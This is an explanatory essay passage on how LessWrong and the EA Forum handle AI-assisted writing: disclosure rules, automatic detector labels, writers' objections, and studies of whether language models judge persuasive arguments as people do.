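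Another commenter wanted to know about a model's role in the research more than in the wording. The rule leaves human-written text unmarked even if a model found the facts or developed the arguments. In the same discussion, users argued about a post on solar storms that LessWrong had recommended to readers. Its author had used LLMs in the research, and an expert had reportedly found most of its plasma physics wrong. Marking who wrote the text would not have caught those errors. A moderator conceded that the post probably had more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought its main argument was sound.

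#### Writers who use AI well

Some of the strongest objections to the rule came from writers who already use AI carefully. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, said he dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. As he read the rule, he would have had to mark several of his popular posts as machine-written, and he expected readers to ignore marked posts as "slop". He said he would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

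The moderators replied that his posts were fine. They had not been thinking of dictation when they wrote the rule, and their detector gave every post he listed a zero. This solves his problem but makes the rule less clear. If a post written with substantial help from a model passes because it doesn't look machine-written, the rule depends partly on style. A careful writer whose model leaves obvious traces could then fare worse than a careless one whose model leaves fewer.

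Nanda suggested letting writers declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator rejected this because people, including some of the site's most respected users, often misjudge whether they do. The studies of edited essays give some reason to agree, since a change as small as a deleted "perhaps" is easy to miss. The moderators offered to check individual posts before publication and exempt writers who do stand behind the text, though they admitted this would be a nuisance.

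Other writers said that they and a model rewrite each other's sentences so often that no distinct block of machine text is left. Putting a whole post in a block would satisfy the rule but would treat months of a researcher's thinking like the output of a single prompt.

*LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal on the writer Gwern's website, would have posts judged by the work put into them instead of by their wording. People could use models freely, but would have to check the references, correct mistakes and improve the text before posting. Under the policy, writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Good prose was once informative because it took effort to write. The policy would restore some of that effort, but moderators can't see how carefully someone checked a draft.

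#### From disclosure to automatic labels

The EA Forum first relied on writers' honesty, requiring them from May 2026 to say at the top of a post if a model had drafted or substantially rewritten the text. Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that the forum dropped this requirement in July because some people added notices when they had used AI only for research, or not at all, while others claimed to have substantially edited their low-effort machine-written posts.

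The forum now runs every post through the detector Pangram and labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The forum set lenient thresholds, so some posts with a little machine-written text get no label. Writers can see their label before publishing and dispute it. This protects people whom the detector misjudges, but it also lets others reword a post until the label disappears.

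Automatic labels remove the advantage of lying about AI use, but they give readers less information than an honest writer could. A writer can explain, for example, that the argument is theirs and a model translated it from Portuguese. Even an error-free detector can't show who did the reasoning. The forum still welcomes such explanations, and Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that they could prevent much of the loss of trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand "partly AI-written" any better than a plain AI label.

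Commenters on the EA Forum disagreed about what readers are entitled to know. Nick Laing wanted to hear a person's own voice and said he had yet to see a brilliant article co-written with AI. Brad West replied that someone can restate a model's faulty reasoning in their own words, while another writer might check every step of an argument a model helped to phrase. Dawn Drescher compared AI to the junior researchers who write up the ideas of busy senior ones.

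Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a different concern, that if a notice makes readers prejudge a post, writers may choose a method that avoids the notice even when that method makes the post worse. Tremlett accepted that the original rule was partly meant to make AI drafting a little more burdensome, but thought the rule would rarely make posts worse. The two forums have published their reasons and experiences, but no test of whether their rules make readers' beliefs more accurate.

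### Asking a model to judge

Readers who don't trust their own reaction to a polished essay could ask a model whether the argument is any good. This would help if models were less swayed by style than people are, or if they could recognise sound reasoning, but the evidence for either is poor.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people explain an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then had eight models play the original poster and judge each reply separately.

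The models misjudged 41 to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so asking several models for a second opinion may add less than it seems to.

The paper's figures hardly support its summary's claim that models favour surface formatting, such as bullet points, more than people do. Formatting multiplied the odds of persuasion by 1.05 for models and 1.06 for people. The effect was statistically significant for models and just missed significance for people, but the researchers had eight times as many judgments from models, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

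People and models differed more clearly on other features. Replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the words of the original post. Confident words such as "certainly" made replies more persuasive to people but had no significant effect on models. Models might be the better judges in that respect, since confident wording adds no evidence. But they gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as appeals to expertise.

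These results concern what persuades people, and a persuasive reply can be wrong, so a model that disagreed with every human reader might still be right about the argument. Kousha and Thelwall's comparison of ChatGPT with expert assessors comes closer to testing quality. In it, ChatGPT tended to rate articles with elaborate abstracts more highly than the experts did.

A narrower request may be more useful than asking a model for a verdict on the whole argument. A reader could ask it to find the source of each statistic in an essay on AGI and any condition the essay left out, such as METR's 50% success rate. The reader could then check both in the original.
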